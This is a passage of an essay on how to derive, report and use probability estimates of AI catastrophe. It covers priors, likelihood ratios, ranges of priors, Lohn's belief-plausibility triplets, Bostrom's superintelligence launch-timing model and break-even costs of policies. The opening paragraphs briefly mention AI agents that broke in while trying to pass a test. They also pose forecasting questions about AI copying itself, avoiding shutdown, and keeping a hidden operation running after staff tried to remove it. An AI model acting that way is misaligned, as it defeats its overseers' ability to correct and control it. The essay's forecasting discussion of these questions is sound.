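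One of the best questions from the 2023 project comes close. The question was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration of such abilities would make them more worried. The worried participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The break-in resembles the demonstration they had in mind in some respects, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and people can now argue indefinitely about whether it should count.

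Suppose Anna and Ben choose a more definite question, based on Cotra's warning. They ask whether, within two years, outside investigators will find that AI agents have kept a hidden operation running inside an AI company after the staff tried to remove it. They agree on a 40% chance of such a finding if a catastrophe is coming and 4% if it isn't, allowing for the chance that the investigators miss it. They also agree on who will investigate and how much access the investigators need, because finding nothing wouldn't be evidence if nobody had looked.

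If the investigators find such an operation, the likelihood ratio is 10, and Anna's estimate rises to 9% and Ben's to 81%. If they find nothing, the ratio is 60 to 96, and Anna's estimate falls to 0.6% and Ben's to 21%. Anna has to accept the 9% and Ben the 21% now, before they know the result.

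## Reporting and using an estimate that rests on a prior

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to restrict AI development, and she asks Anna and Ben for the chance of a catastrophe. Their answers, 1% and 30%, won't help her much unless she knows how they reached them. They could still report a single probability, a range that covers several priors, or separate figures for the evidence on each side. They could also work out which of her decisions depend on the probability, without settling on one.

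### A single probability

Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities as single numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). His simplest argument is that words are too vague. "Very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, though only the second would require overturning known physics. Similarly, "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

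Estimates for one-off events can also be accurate. When the best forecasters give 17% to many events, about 17% of those events happen. An oil trader who relied on their estimate of the chance that a president is impeached would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Alexander says that anyone who still refuses to call such an estimate a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

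Critics object that a probability of 50% can mean either that a coin is known to be fair or that nobody knows anything about the coin. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely one outcome is compared with the others, and that listeners can ask separately how much the speaker knows.

He is right, but the minister then has to ask how easily the estimate could change, because the number alone doesn't show that. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with a uniform prior on its chance of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss starts at 50% for both. After ten heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin but 11/12, or about 92%, for the other. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more research before acting needs to know which kind of 50% they have. The question "what would you say after ten heads?" is clear, even though Alexander dismisses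 "meta-probabilities" as poorly defined outside toy cases.

His own estimates show why this matters. He had earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and in this essay he gives a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100. If he lowered his estimate because of new evidence, that evidence favored survival by about 2 to 1. But he may only have added a deadline, and readers can't tell which he did.

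### The case against using it in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they largely agree with Alexander in principle, but they object to governments acting on these numbers. Unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, a government that stops companies from releasing their AI models has to justify its decision to the people it hurts, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify it.

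Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to persuade a skeptic of a probability. An inductive estimate rests on past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate follows from a model that people trust. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly two-in-three odds of catching a suspect because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are neither suitable past cases nor a reliable theory for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which a forecaster can support only with a good track record on other questions. Such a record may not carry over to a very different question. For example, we wouldn't believe a forecast that aliens will land this year just because the forecaster had called every recent election correctly.

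Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

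The logarithmic scoring rule gives each forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens, and a forecast of 10% scores −2.3. The 1% floor affects only one forecast in a hundred and lowers the score on that forecast by about 0.0025 points. The average penalty over all her forecasts is therefore 0.000025 points. Luck moves individual scores by several tenths of a point, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. She would therefore need on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the penalty could be distinguished from luck, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

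This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

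Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable, but it is still hard to detect in practice. Nobody can collect a thousand questions that resemble AI extinction and have answers soon enough to score, and skill at forecasting plane crashes may not carry over to forecasting AI extinction.

They also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone unsure of the probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, which can be far above the median. But the mean is the right probability for a one-off event, so the incentive to report it doesn't bias the estimate.

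Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about how people interpret these numbers is more convincing. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Experts' estimates achieve nothing if politicians turn them back into the vague fears they were meant to quantify.

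Their argument doesn't show that governments should leave AI alone, though. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader replied that this is hard to claim if nobody can estimate the risk. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is small.

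### A range from several priors

The minister's advisers could use imprecise probability instead of choosing between Anna and Ben. They would start with a set of priors, apply Bayes' rule to each one, and report the lowest and highest results. If the priors run from 1% to 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a range of 9% to 81%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction gives a range of 0.1% to 4%. The minister can see from the width of the range how much the answer still depends on the prior.

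If we admit every prior between 0 and 1 to avoid leaving anyone out, the range of final probabilities never shrinks, however strong the evidence is. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, someone who started at 50% is at 99.9%, someone who started at one in a million is at 0.1%, and someone who started at one in a trillion is at one in a billion. Some prior leads to any final probability we name, so the range runs from 0 to 100% both before and after the evidence.

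To learn anything, the advisers have to exclude some priors. For the dam that stood for 80 years without failing, they could use Beta(*a*, *b*) priors that allow any chance of failure in the first year but count for only two imaginary years of data (*a* + *b* = 2), so that the record can outweigh them. The chance of failure next year is then *a*/82, with *a* between 0 and 2, so the record narrows the range from 0 to 100% down to 0 to 2.4%. If *a* + *b* is 1,000 instead, the same record only narrows the range to between 0 and 93%.

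Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number when the prior matters this much. But somebody chose the 2, and people can dispute the ends of a range as easily as the bounds on a single prior. The ends also depend on the most extreme people in the set. One new adviser who says 90% would triple the top of the minister's range, even if a thousand others agreed with Anna.

The range settles her decision if the same choice is best at both ends. Otherwise she needs another rule. If she plans for the worst case, the most pessimistic adviser's estimate determines the decision, regardless of the others' estimates. If she averages over the range, she has to weight its members, which amounts to using a single prior.

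### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- How strongly does the evidence support a star on the next roll? We know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
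- How plausible is a star? All three unseen sides could have stars, which would make four, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility, or what remains after removing the evidence against.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides we have seen has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

He writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], which adds up to 1. *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is

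*C*/(*C* + *N*)

Different triplets can give the same probability. For [0.25, 0.75, 0], the formula gives 0.25/1, or 25%. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 0.001/0.004, which is also 25%. The first triplet describes an expert who knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second describes an expert who knows almost nothing. The last column of the table shows the probabilities we get if we instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

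| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn suggests that some worried experts who say "25%" may mean the last row, in which they have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. But his formula converts that triplet to a probability of 100%.

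The formula leaves out *I*, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide the same way as the evidence we have, much as one might assume that people who didn't answer a survey were burgled as often as those who did. This may be tolerable for a die with half its sides showing, but the expert who is 99.6% ignorant would be extrapolating from almost nothing.

The method is most useful for locating a disagreement. Lohn shows that a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person who puts it at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The skeptic's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the other's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on the case for catastrophe and could focus on the case against it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome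 and how strong it is against.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If each assigns the rest of their triplet to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on which standard rule is used. Dempster's rule gives a combined figure of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the wide variation between rules is an important shortcoming.

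The 4.2% also depends on a prior, because two people's probabilities can't be combined properly without knowing where each person started. Bayes' rule gives 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and each found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had both started at 1%, then reaching 15% and 20% would mean that each had found strong evidence for catastrophe, and their combined estimate should be 81%.

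The minister might hear that catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Those figures describe the evidence well, but she can't calculate an expected loss from them without deciding what to assume about the 99.6% in between. She can't use Plausibility to rank threats either, because anything that nobody has investigated scores close to 100%, including Russell's teapot if only searches count as evidence. She also doesn't know how much each policy would cost or how far it would reduce the risk.

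### Trying every probability

Some decisions are the same whatever the risk is. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans, using chances of catastrophe from 1% to 99%.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He supposes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful launch would cure aging and raise this to 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

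(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97.1%. If success would add only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to 33.3%. Anna and Ben would both launch under either assumption, so their disagreement about the risk makes no difference here.

It does matter once they can wait. In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for 3% less for each year further in the future it is.

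| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| None, with a 3% discount rate | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

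If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is better only when the starting risk is above about 19%. Anna would launch at once, and by Bostrom's formula Ben would wait about four and a half years. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and both would launch. With a 3% discount rate and no progress, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. That drop is much larger than the change most arguments about AI could make to anyone's estimate.

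The choice of whose lives count makes even more difference. Bostrom counts only people alive today. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, only that it may be part of a better one. A commenter objected that the choice of view practically determines the answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept more. Other commenters pointed out that AI might bring outcomes worse than death, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Either possibility would lower the risk worth taking.

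In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he favors developing the system quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system.

He also models a case in which nobody knows the initial risk but developers can test the system. He gives equal weight to seven possible values of the risk, from 1% to 99%, and calls this agnostic, although it implies a 50% chance of catastrophe. In his model, the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a single pass would lower that 50% to about 20%. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. This rule is more useful to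 the minister than another argument about the initial 50%, provided that she is willing to act on the test results.

### Three policies and one flip

The minister can do the same for her own options. A policy is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe, times the share of that risk the policy removes, times the loss from a catastrophe, exceeds the cost. The break-even chance is therefore

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

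Suppose she values the loss at $1,000 trillion. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance | Anna (1%) | Ben (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting AI companies | $5 billion | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Two-year pause | $5 trillion | 25% | 2% | No | Yes |
| Permanent ban | $400 trillion | 90% | 44% | No | No |

Anna and Ben agree about inspections and about the ban, so the minister can decide both without settling who is right. Only the decision about the pause depends on their priors, and even that doesn't require a precise figure. If she gives Ben's estimate more than about a 3.5% chance of being right and Anna's the rest, the weighted average is above 2%, and the pause is worthwhile.

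The third column deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. If the pause removes only 2.5% of the risk, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 20%. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful countries. If a pause would increase the overall risk, no estimate of that risk, however high, can justify it. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which they can't learn from a probability of doom alone.

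Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. Looking for policies that suit a range of estimates is sound, but requiring them to help even if the risk is negligible makes the choice depend on the lowest estimate. Inspections would fail that test unless they also caught smaller problems. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, to warn about infinite losses. If someone values extinction at minus infinity, the break-even chance is zero for every policy that removes any of the risk, so the calculation gives the same result for a $5 billion policy as for a $400 trillion one.

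### Judging someone else's figure

Five questions are enough to check most estimates. Alexander's 20% is a useful test case because he explains his reasoning more openly than most people who give a number.

1. **What is the event, and by what date?** His is clear: AI destroys all humans before 2100. "Doom" without a definition or a deadline isn't. The figure should also say whether it assumes that people will try to prevent the event.
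2. **What was the prior, and where did it come from?** Alexander says that it should be low because most technologies don't destroy the world, but higher for AI than for a new way of cracking walnuts. He doesn't give a number.
3. **What likelihood ratio does the evidence need to have?** If he started at 0.1%, reaching 20% takes a ratio of about 250. If he started at 5%, it takes less than 5. Ask which observations supply it, and whether they are independent.
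4. **What would other reasonable priors give?** With a ratio of 250, someone who started at 0.01% would end at 2.4%, and someone who started at 1% would end at 72%. If the decision is the same across that range, the minister can stop here.
5. **What observation would change the figure, by how much, and when could anyone make it?** People with low estimates should have to answer this too. If someone can't name anything that would change their number before the decision is due, the minister should treat it as a prior, whatever they call it.
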